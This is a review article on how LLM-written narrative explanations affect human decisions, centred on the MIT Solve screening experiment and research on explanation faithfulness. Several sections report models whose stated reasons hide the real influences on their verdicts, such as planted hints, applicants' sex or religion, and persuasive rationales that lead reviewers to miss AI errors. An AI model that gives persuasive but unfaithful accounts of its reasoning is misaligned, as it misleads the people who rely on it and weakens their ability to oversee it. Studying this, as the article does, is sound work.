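# Narrative AI explanations and human decisions: effects on quality, scrutiny and accountability

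## What a narrative explanation adds to a recommendation

AI systems advise on many decisions that people still make, such as whether to grant a loan or which diagnosis to pursue. A system can recommend an option alone or add written reasons. Large language models, which are programs that generate text, can now write such reasons at almost no cost, and researchers have begun to test how reading them affects people's decisions.

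MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social ventures, received 531 applications to its 2024 challenge on health equity. Its staff usually reject about half of the applications before the judges start reading. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on this screening, reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. Reviewers saw a two-and-a-half-minute countdown for each application and assessed it on five criteria: whether it was complete and intelligible, whether a prototype existed, whether the project addressed the challenge, whether the project relied on technology, and whether the application was good enough to send to an outside judge.

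A reviewer might see an application with only the recommendation "reject" from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. If the reviewer doubts the recommendation, they have no stated reasons to examine and can only go back to the application.

A narrative explanation would add about 200 words of reasons to the same verdict. In an imagined example, the reasons are that the applicants have designed a diagnostic kit but built nothing a clinic could use, and that they mention partner hospitals without naming any. The reviewer could then look for the prototype, but could also skip the search because the paragraph resembles what a careful colleague would write after reading the whole file. If the applicants complained, the paragraph could also serve as the reply.

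A *bare recommendation* states only the option to choose, sometimes with a confidence number. Some studies call it a black-box recommendation. A *narrative explanation* gives reasons for a recommendation in connected prose, usually written by a language model.

### Prose and scores

Most explanations of AI output that predate language models consist of numbers. SHAP, a widely used method, scores each input by how far it moved a particular prediction from the model's average prediction. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) presents one credit decision in three forms. The applicant is a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and wants 3,632 euros for a car. The loan amount scores +0.13, which moves the prediction towards bad risk. Her age scores −0.12, her housing −0.04, and the purpose of the loan and her sex −0.03 each.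 The five scores sum to −0.09, and the model classes her as a good risk.

A plain description only turns that list into sentences ("the second most important feature is..."). The narrative version arranges the features into a plot. It starts with the loan amount as a threat, presents her age as the "strongest counterweight" and her status as a renter as a further reassurance, and concludes that the combined factors outweigh the initial concern.

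Cedro and Martens define a narrative by four properties: continuous structure, cause and effect, fluent language and varied vocabulary. One of their tests for continuity is to shuffle the sentences and measure how much harder the text becomes for a language model to predict. The difficulty should rise sharply for a story and hardly at all for a list. These properties all concern form, so a false account could pass every such test. In the credit example, the narrative also makes the role of the applicant's sex harder to see. The list shows at once that the model counted her sex, and by how much. The narrative mentions it in the same clause as the car loan, as one of some "smaller effects", without a number. Neither version gives a reason why renting a home should make someone a better risk, though the word "softens" makes it feel as if there were one.

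Still, lists of feature scores are hard to use, so people began writing narratives. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) offered an early tool for turning SHAP scores into prose with GPT-4, because SHAP scores every feature a model uses, often dozens or hundreds of them. According to the summary in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), general users found the resulting stories more convincing than the raw scores in 93% of cases. They also tended to understand the model's reasoning much better when tested on it, but their agreement with the model's decisions did not change.

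In the credit example, the language model narrated scores computed from another model. The MIT Solve reviewer's paragraph has no such scores behind it. GPT-4 produced its reasons and its estimate of the chance of passing in one continuous run of text. Lane and colleagues treat the reasons as plausible stories that fit the output and don't claim that they reveal the model's inner workings. The persuasiveness of such a text doesn't show whether it is a *faithful explanation*, meaning one that states what actually produced the output.

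### Catching errors and answering for decisions

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (Miller, 2023) reports that people often ignored the advice of early decision-support tools because they distrusted it, or else followed it blindly. Designers had assumed that people would weigh a recommendation and follow it when they should. Explanations were meant to reduce both distrust and blind following, since a reader who sees the reasons can accept good advice with more confidence and notice when a reason is bad. They should therefore reduce *overreliance*, which is following a wrong recommendation, and lead to more *productive overrides*, in which the person rejects a wrong recommendation and decides correctly.

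Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes experiments in which Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave online workers an AI's proposed exit from a maze. Turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance, since checking them took as much effort as solving the maze. A highlighted route that visibly ran through a wall did reduce it, especially in the hardest mazes. Our reviewer's paragraph is only partly easy to check. A reader can check the claim that no prototype exists with a quick search, but checking a claim that the project is too weak for an outside judge requires reading the whole application, which is the work the AI was meant to save.

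Another hope is that a narrative explanation will help people who were not involved in the decision, such as a rejected applicant who asks why or a manager who audits last month's decisions. A written rationale seems well suited to *process accountability*, under which reviewers must justify how they reached a decision, rather than *outcome accountability*, under which only the result counts.

But an account of how a decision arose doesn't necessarily justify it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts Tajouri and colleagues' distinction between an explanation, which describes how someone or something made a decision, and a justification, which gives reasons that make the decision acceptable. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of how people understand explainability and contestability in public-sector AI, similarly separates descriptive explainability from normative explainability, or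 justifiability. "The model gave heavy weight to the missing test results" would explain our reviewer's "reject". "The rules require a prototype and these applicants have none" would be a justification, but a good one only if both claims are true.

Suppose they do have one, and describe it in an attachment. *Substantive defensibility* is a decision's ability to withstand an informed check of its evidence and reasoning. The rejection has almost none, because anyone who opens the attachment will see the mistake. *Presentational defensibility* is the ease with which someone can make a decision look justified to a person who does not check it. The rejection has plenty, because the paragraph provides a ready-made justification. With a bare "reject", the reviewer would have had to write the reasons personally, and might have found the attachment while looking for them. A reviewer who checks the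 paragraph's claims and finds them true gains both kinds of defensibility. The text is the same whether or not the reviewer checks it, so nobody can infer from a fluent rationale that a person has checked it.

A narrative explanation also gives the applicant who receives it some basis for challenging the decision, but a limited one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks the grounds for challenging an algorithmic decision in four levels and finds that AI explanations, even combined with human intuition, reach only the lowest two. At best, they show that the model gets some similar case wrong. To show that it got the applicant's own case wrong, a challenger needs other evidence, such as disagreement about that case among equally good models.

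Narrative explanations may lead readers to stop checking recommendations. Miller uses the name "Bluster" for an adviser who encourages this. Bluster always says which answer it thinks is right, even when it is not confident, and then explains why; if the reasons do not convince the reader, it has little else to offer. Because every reason supports the same option, a reader who sees only those reasons may come to see it as the only reasonable choice (*apparent inevitability*), whatever the evidence for the alternatives. Miller also cites experiments in which most participants barely engaged with explanations, and in which people became overconfident after reading explanations that contained no useful information. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that narratives in the MIT Solve experiment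 increased compliance but did not improve decisions compared with recommendations alone.

### When more agreement means better decisions

Greater compliance with advice that is mostly right will usually improve people's decisions, but the effect depends on which recommendations they start to follow. This effect is simple to calculate for a decision with two options.

Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right. Let *c* be the rate at which people follow its advice when it is right, and *w* the rate at which they follow it when it is wrong. A person can reach the correct decision by following right advice, which happens in a share *pc* of all cases. The person can also reject wrong advice. With only two options, whoever rejects the wrong one lands on the right one, and this happens in a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*). Hence:

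accuracy = *pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)

*Reliance*, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation, is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*. Following wrong advice raises reliance but lowers accuracy, which is the only difference between the expressions for the two.

If adding a narrative leaves the recommendations unchanged, accuracy changes by *p* times the rise in *c*, minus (1 − *p*) times the rise in *w*. The explanation therefore helps only if the first term is larger than the second. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the two are equal when *w* rises 7/3 times as much as *c*. People can therefore become much more likely to follow wrong advice before the losses outweigh the gains.

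The numbers in this invented example were chosen to fall just past that point. Reviewers screen 100 proposals, and the AI gets 70 of them right. When reviewers see only the recommendations, they follow correct ones at a rate of 0.85 and wrong ones at a rate of 0.60. When narratives are added, the rates rise to 0.89 and 0.70. The fractions in the table are averages over many such batches.

| Invented example, 100 proposals | Bare recommendation | Narrative explanation |
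|---|---:|---:|
| Right advice followed (of 70) | 59.5 | 62.3 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 30) | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| Productive overrides (of 30) | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Correct decisions | 71.5 | 71.3 |
| Recommendations followed | 77.5 | 83.3 |
| Discernment (*c* − *w*) | 0.25 | 0.19 |

With the narrative, people make 2.8 more correct decisions because they accept more good advice, and 3.0 fewer because they catch fewer errors, so accuracy hardly changes. Reliance rises by almost six points, and a manager who tracked only reliance might report that the explanations had succeeded. *Discernment* (last row), the gap between how often a person follows correct advice and how often the same person follows wrong advice, shrinks by about a quarter.

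The formula gives every mistake equal weight. A funder who thinks losing a brilliant proposal is worse than reading a dull one would have to weight the errors differently, and could then find a difference of more than 0.2 of a decision between the same two columns.

Agreement with an AI is a poor measure of decision quality. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven and overrides the other three. If the person follows the seven right ones, they score 100%. If they follow all three wrong ones and four of the right ones, they score 40%. Reliance is 70% in both cases. Someone who picks the seven at random can expect to score 58%, and that expected score rises with the number of recommendations followed, reaching 70% when the person follows all ten.

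Accuracy alone can also mislead. Schoeffer and colleagues compare two hypothetical explanations that both raise decision accuracy from 50% to 60% with the same AI. With one, people follow only 30% of the AI's advice, all of it correct. With the other, they follow 90%, including all of the wrong advice. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would rate the two explanations equally.

Researchers often collect measures that don't show whether people relied on AI appropriately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that did measure this and excluded several others that had recorded only things like accuracy, agreement with the AI, or how often people switched their answer. They also point out that agreement includes cases in which the person would have chosen the same option without advice. In a two-option task, someone choosing at random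 would agree with the AI about half the time.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in Germany and Austria judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also read the model's written explanations. This group followed right advice in 74.6% of cases, compared with 69.9% for the others. They followed wrong advice in 62.3% of cases, compared with 60.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Weighting these differences by how often the advice was right or wrong gives an accuracy gain of about 2.9 points (three quarters of 4.7 minus one quarter of 2.3), which matches the gain that Mishra and colleagues measured.

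This benefit is real and came from the explanations, but only because participants agreed with an adviser that was usually right. There is no sign in the experiment that they got better at telling good advice from bad. Average accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% across the four versions of the display, below the 75% that a participant would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

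## Whether the text gives the model's actual reasons

Participants in the used-car experiment read a language model's reasons but could not tell whether those reasons had produced its verdict. How a system generates a narrative explanation partly determines what readers can learn from it about the cause of a recommendation.

### How the text comes about

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, based on all the text so far. In one part of the experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, GPT-4o predicted whether students would pass a course. The prompt told it to decide first and "then using a persuasive style, give a brief explanation". Because the model wrote its reasons after the verdict, they cannot have caused it. The reasons may still describe what did cause it, but the model could satisfy the prompt by arguing persuasively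 for its verdict even if that description was wrong.

A prompt can also ask for the reasons before the verdict, an order that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls explain-then-predict. The verdict can then depend on the reasons, a dependence that *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) calls causal faithfulness. This differs from what the same paper calls explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the text correctly describes how the model decided. Putting the reasons first guarantees neither, because the model might have reached the same verdict without them or relied on something they leave out.

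When a model writes its recommendation and explanation in one run, as GPT-4 did for MIT Solve, a reviewer who sees only the finished screen cannot tell which it wrote first, because the software can display them in either order.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking a model for reasons can also change its verdict. GPT-4o's predictions were the same across three styles of explanation for 55 of the 58 students. The differences for the other three may be due to chance, but an organisation that adds narratives to an existing system can't assume that the recommendations will stay the same.

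Stories like the credit example usually come from a different process, according to *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026). Software ranks the SHAP scores by size and puts the largest into a prompt for a separate language model. The narrative has a firmer basis because the scores are calculated from the model that made the prediction. But the language model has no other information about that model, so anything it adds to the scores is a guess.

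### Stories built from feature scores

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, by David Martens and colleagues, prompted GPT-4 to write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences. The prompt also included whether the prediction had turned out to be correct.

The 93% figure from the previous section is the share of yes answers that 66 members of the public gave when asked whether a story was a convincing interpretation of the prediction. They saw no SHAP scores, so the result does not show that the stories were more convincing than the scores would have been. Data scientists, who did see the scores, found the stories convincing in 77.8% of cases. Five of them objected that the stories made assumptions, and one response described a narrative as "postulating beyond the facts".

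The comprehension test was a proper comparison. Sixty-eight people answered questions about credit decisions, sometimes with a story and sometimes with a SHAP plot.

| Task | With story | With SHAP plot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pick the best summary of why the applicant got this assessment | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Say how a change in two features would affect the model's decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Pick the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
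| Make the credit decision oneself (share agreeing with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The difference on the third task could easily be due to chance. The gain on the second task is smaller than on the first but more informative, because that question is about what the model would do, not only what the text says. The equal shares in the last row are evidence against the idea that people always accept a readable story. But with 68 participants and one decision per format, the test could have missed a modest difference.

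A story can also misstate its input. In the published example, a rejected applicant rents, has less than 100 Deutsche Marks in savings and is unemployed. In GPT-4's story, the applicant lives in "their own house" and has "significant" savings.

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for catching such mistakes. Its Narrator turns SHAP scores into prose in the style of a few sample texts. Its Grader uses a separate GPT-4o prompt to rate how accurately and completely the prose reports the scores and how well it matches the desired style, and a word count to measure conciseness. The system can hide a poorly rated narrative and show a graph instead. On 50 test narratives, the Grader's accuracy ratings agreed with human labels 96% of the time. The Grader did worse on some new material. It gave one set of narratives about malicious PDF files zero for accuracy, possibly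 because they used words like "larger" and it had no information about typical file sizes.

The Grader compares the prose only with the scores, not with the predicting model. It also has little basis for judging reasons that a narrator adds. One sample sentence in *Explingo* attributes a house's high price to its "prime location in Ocean View". The scores contain only the neighbourhood's name and a dollar amount, and the narrator added "prime" as a possible explanation for the link between them. *How good is my story?* (2024) treats such additions as assumptions, separate from faithfulness, because nobody can check them against the SHAP table.

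### Changing the input

When a language model explains its own verdict, there is no table of scores to compare with the text. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that the actual reasoning behind the model's prediction is usually unknown. Researchers therefore change part of the input, see whether the verdict changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention what they changed.

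*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this test. The researchers gave a model a sentence about a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and asked whether it supported the statement "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral", explaining that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the answer became "contradiction", which is sensible. But the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

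Atanasova and colleagues inserted words into common-sense questions and found that, for up to 59% of the questions in one set, the model's explanation left out inserted words that had changed its answer. They used T5-base, a very small model by current standards, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. A model could also pass the test by repeating the whole input as its explanation, since that would include every inserted word. Siegel and colleagues fixed this by comparing how often explanations mention words that changed the answer with how often they mention words that made no difference. A model that repeats everything mentions both equally often, so it gets no credit. Across 75 models, larger and more capable ones did better. However, these were ordinary common-sense questions, where the real reason for an answer is usually also an acceptable one to give.

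A model's explanation of a hiring choice can leave out a factor that affected the choice. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. One was a 54-year-old man who was intelligent and compassionate. The other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 runs, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' sexes, the model chose the 54-year-old, now described as a woman, 70% of the time. One explanation from the first version cited the younger applicant's problem-solving skills, and one from the second cited the older applicant's experience. None of the explanations mentioned sex.

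### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, but the working often omits something that influenced the answer. Researchers usually test for this by planting a hint in a question, such as a suggestion that the user favours a particular option, and checking whether the working mentions the hint when it changes the answer. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

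Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates are rough, since different ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers, which matters more for people who see only the model's final advice. Young infers that the models suppress the information, but final answers are also shorter and leave most things out, and a keyword count can't separate these two explanations.

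Another test measures whether the answer needed the written steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, and calls their reasoning "decorative". For OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, 74–88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on the sixth, which consisted of medical questions. So even a model whose written steps usually matter may write steps that hardly affect its answer in medicine, a field where people most want reasons.

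Planted hints are artificial, and advisers in real use work with ordinary files. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model first read some files and proposed factors that might matter. The researchers then created pairs of files that differed in one factor, ran the tested model on both, and counted how often the decision changed. They counted a factor as a hidden influence when it reliably shifted decisions in one direction and the model's stated reasons cited it in no more than 30% of the changed cases.

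Every model had at least one such factor. Sex and ethnicity were the most common, with models generally favouring women and minority applicants. In some models, good English or a formal tone helped loan applicants. These factors moved acceptance rates by between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, so most individual verdicts would have been the same without them, and the stated reasons may describe those verdicts well enough. But a reader can't tell from the text which verdicts the factors changed.

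### Explaining a decision or only narrating it

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) sets out what it would take for a language model's account of a human choice to count as an explanation. A model may predict what someone will choose and write a plausible rationale for the choice, but neither shows that the rationale identifies what produced it. A model could combine accurate prediction with persuasive writing without identifying the cause. The same distinction applies to models that explain their own advice.

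Suppose a model predicts which gambles people will accept and attributes their choices to a dislike of losses. Wang would require the researchers to specify what this explanation is supposed to track and test it where rival explanations predict something different, for instance by changing what counts as a loss. They would also have to show that a narrator given only the predicted choice and told to write reasons for it would fail the same test. Any success would apply only to the kind of decision they had tested. Wang argues that most current evidence supports weaker conclusions, not that language models can never explain decisions.

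The best evidence in favour of models' explanations of themselves includes a comparison with such a narrator. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had other models predict the verdicts on slightly different cases, with and without the explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

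gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 80% of verdicts correctly without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so all the models' explanations carried some information. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that human readers also predicted better with explanations and became more confident.

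Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The difference is consistent across all five model families, and they conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Yet the unrelated model's explanations still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what readers learned did not depend on the model explaining its own answer. This may be because the models weigh such cases similarly.

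In about 6–9% of cases, the leading models gave explanations that misled every observer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve.

People can also give inaccurate reasons for their choices. Wang cites a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people may lack direct access to the processes behind their own judgements. Wang also cites a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, in which people gave convincing reasons for choices after the experimenters had secretly switched the outcome. These people were presumably sincere, but that did not make their reasons accurate. According to Wang, psychologists treat what people say about their choices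 as data to check, not as a direct view of the causes. Wang offers this as an answer to the objection that we accept such reasons from colleagues every day and should not ask more of a machine.

A model's stated reasons are also easier to test than a person's in one respect, because a person would remember the case from one trial to the next. Matton and colleagues could ask GPT-3.5 about the same two nurses a hundred times, then swap the nurses' sexes and repeat the test.

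### Checking the claims instead

The cause of a recommendation may not matter if the reader can check the reasons given for it. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate, not as reports of how the model reached its conclusion. If our MIT Solve reviewer confirms that a required prototype is missing, the rejection is justified even if the applicants' clumsy English tipped the model towards "reject", and the explanation was still useful because it directed the reviewer to the missing prototype.

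When no rule settles what follows from a fact, a model can cite the same fact for opposite verdicts, as a loan example from Arcuschin and colleagues shows. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of an application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, describing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, saying that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither text gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the verdict changed.

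A loan officer who checked the debt ratio would have found it correct both times. The text gave the ratio a different weight each time, but the officer could not have checked the weight, because no document in the file specifies how much a debt ratio should count. This would be true even if the system linked every claim to a passage in the record.

The officer could treat the text as an argument, which should mean ignoring the model's weighting and judging the facts afresh. But then the officer is making most of the decision, and the model has still selected the facts presented in the text. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves warn that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Their two positions are compatible if the reader uses the text only to think about the case. The text needs to be faithful if the reader uses it to decide whether to trust the system with the next file,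 or offers it to an auditor or court as a record of how the decision was made.

A model's explanation is easier to test when it states what change to the input would have reversed its verdict. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the model is asked to edit the input as little as possible to reverse its own verdict, and the researchers then run it on the edited input to check whether the verdict changes. A single run may mislead. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the same input can produce different outputs and that even a missing comma can alter a prediction. A funder could repeat the test on many applications before adopting the system, but a reviewer with two and a half minutes per file would not have time.

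## How explanations reduce overrides of the AI

The MIT Solve reviewers worked under the same time pressure. Lane and colleagues collected the reviewers' decisions between April and June 2024 and have written them up in three main versions, dated 2024, 2025 and 2026. Their assessment of narrative explanations has become less favourable with each version.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers drew 48 proposals at random from the contest's 531 and recruited 228 people to screen them. The 72 they classed as experts were 20 MIT Solve employees and 52 of its judges and affiliates. These experts knew the contest but not necessarily medicine. The other 156 were 113 business undergraduates at the University of Washington and 43 members of a leadership programme for low-income students and recent graduates.

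MIT Solve's staff check each proposal against the five criteria in order and reject it at the first one it fails. They regard the criteria on prototype, challenge and technology as factual, and those on intelligibility and overall quality as matters of opinion. Lane and colleagues call the first group objective and the second subjective.

GPT-4 assessed each proposal once per criterion. The researchers gave it one passing and one failing example from the previous year's contest and instructed it to pass only proposals that clearly met the criterion. It wrote out its reasoning, then gave a probability that the proposal passed that criterion. The researchers set the threshold at 75% for every criterion, so a probability of 70% on just one was enough for a "reject" recommendation. This made GPT-4 stricter than reviewers who saw no advice. It recommended passing 20 of the 48 proposals (42%),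 while those reviewers passed 68% of the proposals they read.

Each reviewer worked in two of three conditions: no AI advice, a bare recommendation on each criterion, or the same recommendations with narrative explanations. Reviewers were randomly assigned their two conditions, the order of those conditions, and the proposals they saw. They screened between 5 and 15 proposals in each condition, making 3,002 decisions in all. On average, more than 20 people judged each proposal in each condition, and GPT-4's verdict on a proposal never varied, so differences between the conditions can't come from one group having had better proposals. Reviewers could apparently open a machine-written summary of the proposal in all three conditions, so even the condition without advice included some AI input.

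### Which decisions changed

Reviewers with either kind of advice rejected proposals 9 percentage points more often than reviewers without advice. Sorting the decisions by GPT-4's recommendation shows where the extra rejections came from. The percentages are the shares of reviewers who passed the proposal.

| GPT-4's verdict | Proposals | No AI advice | Bare recommendation | Narrative explanation |
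|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass | 20 | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on objective criteria | 11 | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 17 | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

The explanations mattered for the 17 proposals that GPT-4 rejected as a matter of opinion. Three quarters of reviewers without advice passed these proposals. The pass rate fell to 56% with a bare "reject" and to 44.5% with a "reject" and reasons. The difference between the last two rates is the 12-point rise in adherence that the 2024 paper reports, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance alone (p = 0.006). The explanations made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing, and no reliable difference when it rejected a proposal on a factual point.

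Even here, most of the influence came from the verdict. The verdict alone lowered the pass rate by 20 points, and adding reasons brought the drop to 32 points.

The experts, who knew the contest, followed a written case against a proposal at least as readily as the students did. A narrative in favour of a proposal raised the students' pass rate by about 16 points, but the experts' by only 3, which could be chance.

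In the 2025 version, Lane and colleagues lead with a different result, that reviewers with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with GPT-4's verdict, with the strongest effect when GPT-4 advised rejection. This is compatible with the 9 points in the earlier version. By a rough calculation from the table, advice to reject moved about 14 of every 100 decisions towards rejection, and advice to pass moved about 4 towards passing. That gives a net rise in rejections of about 10 points (14 − 4) and a rise in agreement of about 18 (14 + 4).

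### Whether the decisions improved

More agreement with the AI is an improvement only if its advice is good, as the accuracy formula in the opening section implies. The researchers therefore needed an independent assessment of which proposals deserved to pass. MIT Solve judges separately rated six proposals each on fit with the challenge, innovativeness, feasibility and impact. If reviewers choose well, the proposals they pass should have higher average ratings than the ones they reject. That gap can be calculated from an appendix to the 2024 paper. The ratings were mostly between 3 and 4 points.

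| Judges' rating of passed minus rejected proposals | No AI advice | Bare recommendation | Narrative explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of advice helped reviewers separate better proposals from worse ones. The 2024 paper concludes that bare recommendations worked best, but the largest difference between the last two columns is 0.07 of a point, not much more than the statistical uncertainty in the estimates. The 2025 version draws the safer conclusion that both kinds of advice were better than no advice and that the narratives did not improve quality.

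Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of the first version for executives, called the narrative approach "particularly effective" because reviewers followed the AI more often.

In the 2025 version, reviewers with narratives still did better than reviewers without AI, but the 2026 revision no longer shows this advantage. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the revision as finding that bare recommendations improve decision quality, "whereas narrative explanations do not, despite inducing higher compliance".

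The number of reviewers is still 228, so the change probably comes from a new analysis, not new data. In the benchmark Wright describes, an independent expert panel judged whether each proposal should have advanced. A yes-or-no benchmark treats all wrong rejections alike, whereas an average rating gives more weight to proposals far above or below the rest, and this difference may be enough to alter the result. In the revision, reviewers with narratives were especially ready to follow advice to reject, a pattern it calls asymmetric compliance, and so turned down more proposals that the panel would have advanced. Wright gives no figures for any of this, so the quotations show the direction of the revised finding but not its size. Wright also calls the reviewers experienced, although two thirds of them were students or recent graduates.

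In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, co-author Charles Ayoubi discusses proposals that GPT-4 rejected but experts rated highly. He says reviewers who saw only the recommendation overrode the mistake 80% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also saw a narrative. These overrides are productive, so halving them is much more alarming than a 12-point change in adherence.

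The 40-point fall described in the podcast probably depends on very few proposals. Across all 28 proposals that GPT-4 rejected, the pass rate was about 41% with bare recommendations and 35% with narratives, a difference of roughly 6 points. If the podcast describes the same decisions, a 40-point fall on only four good proposals would account for that entire difference. If many more of the 28 had been good, narratives would have had to make reviewers override GPT-4's sound rejections more often, and none of the versions reports that. So the fall may be due largely to what GPT-4 wrote about a handful of projects.

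Still, a fall of that size would matter. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each proposal independently and confer if they disagree. If each has an 80% chance of overriding a wrong rejection, both will miss it 4% of the time. If the chance is 40%, both will miss it 36% of the time. The 36% figure assumes that their errors are unrelated, which is doubtful if they have read the same AI explanation. The outside judges can turn down a weak proposal that the screeners pass, but they never see a good one that the screeners reject.

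### Reading in place of checking

According to the revision, as Wright quotes it, narratives suppress productive overrides, in which people catch the AI's mistakes, "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". A narrative immediately gives the reviewer a reason, which a bare "reject" does not, and the reviewer may then feel that they have examined the proposal when they have only examined GPT-4's account of it.

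Some of the 2024 data fit this account. Reviewers' average time per proposal differed by only about two seconds across the three conditions, but 200 words usually take more than half a minute to read. Anyone who read the explanation therefore had to take that time from something else, most likely the application. The explanations also had their effect on the subjective criteria, which are the hardest to check. Stanford HAI mentions a reading task with the same drawback as the maze directions. Checking the AI's explained summary took as much work as doing the task, and people accepted the AI's answer.

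The experiment also offers clues about why advice to reject influenced reviewers much more than advice to pass. Reviewers already passed 78% of the proposals that GPT-4 favoured, so a written case for them could change little. Interviews with reviewers suggested that people give a proposal the benefit of the doubt when they have no clear reason to reject it, and a paragraph of criticism gives them one. In the 2025 version, Lane and colleagues add that reviewers were swayed by how persuasive the narratives were and how consistent they were across the five criteria. They take this as a sign that people use coherence as a shortcut.

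All of this is at most indirect evidence that people stopped checking. The most direct measure is a record of mouse clicks, which the software kept for everyone except MIT Solve's own staff. The 2024 paper's abstract reports that deeper engagement with GPT-4's objective rejections led to more overrides, especially with narratives. If so, explanations sometimes prompt scrutiny.

The estimates support a narrower claim. In every condition, reviewers who clicked more passed fewer of the proposals that GPT-4 had rejected on objective criteria. Without AI advice, a reviewer who clicked 2.7 times as much as another (one unit on the paper's logarithmic scale) had a pass rate 39 percentage points lower. With narratives, the difference was 11 points. (The paper's text wrongly converts these figures into odds, since the model estimates probabilities directly.) So among reviewers with narratives, those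 who clicked a lot did not override GPT-4 more than those who clicked little.

GPT-4's apparent influence did shrink as reviewers clicked more. At five clicks, the pass rate for these proposals was about 32 percentage points lower among reviewers who saw a narrative than among those who saw no advice. By about 15 clicks the difference had disappeared, as one would expect if people who look into a proposal themselves depend less on the AI.

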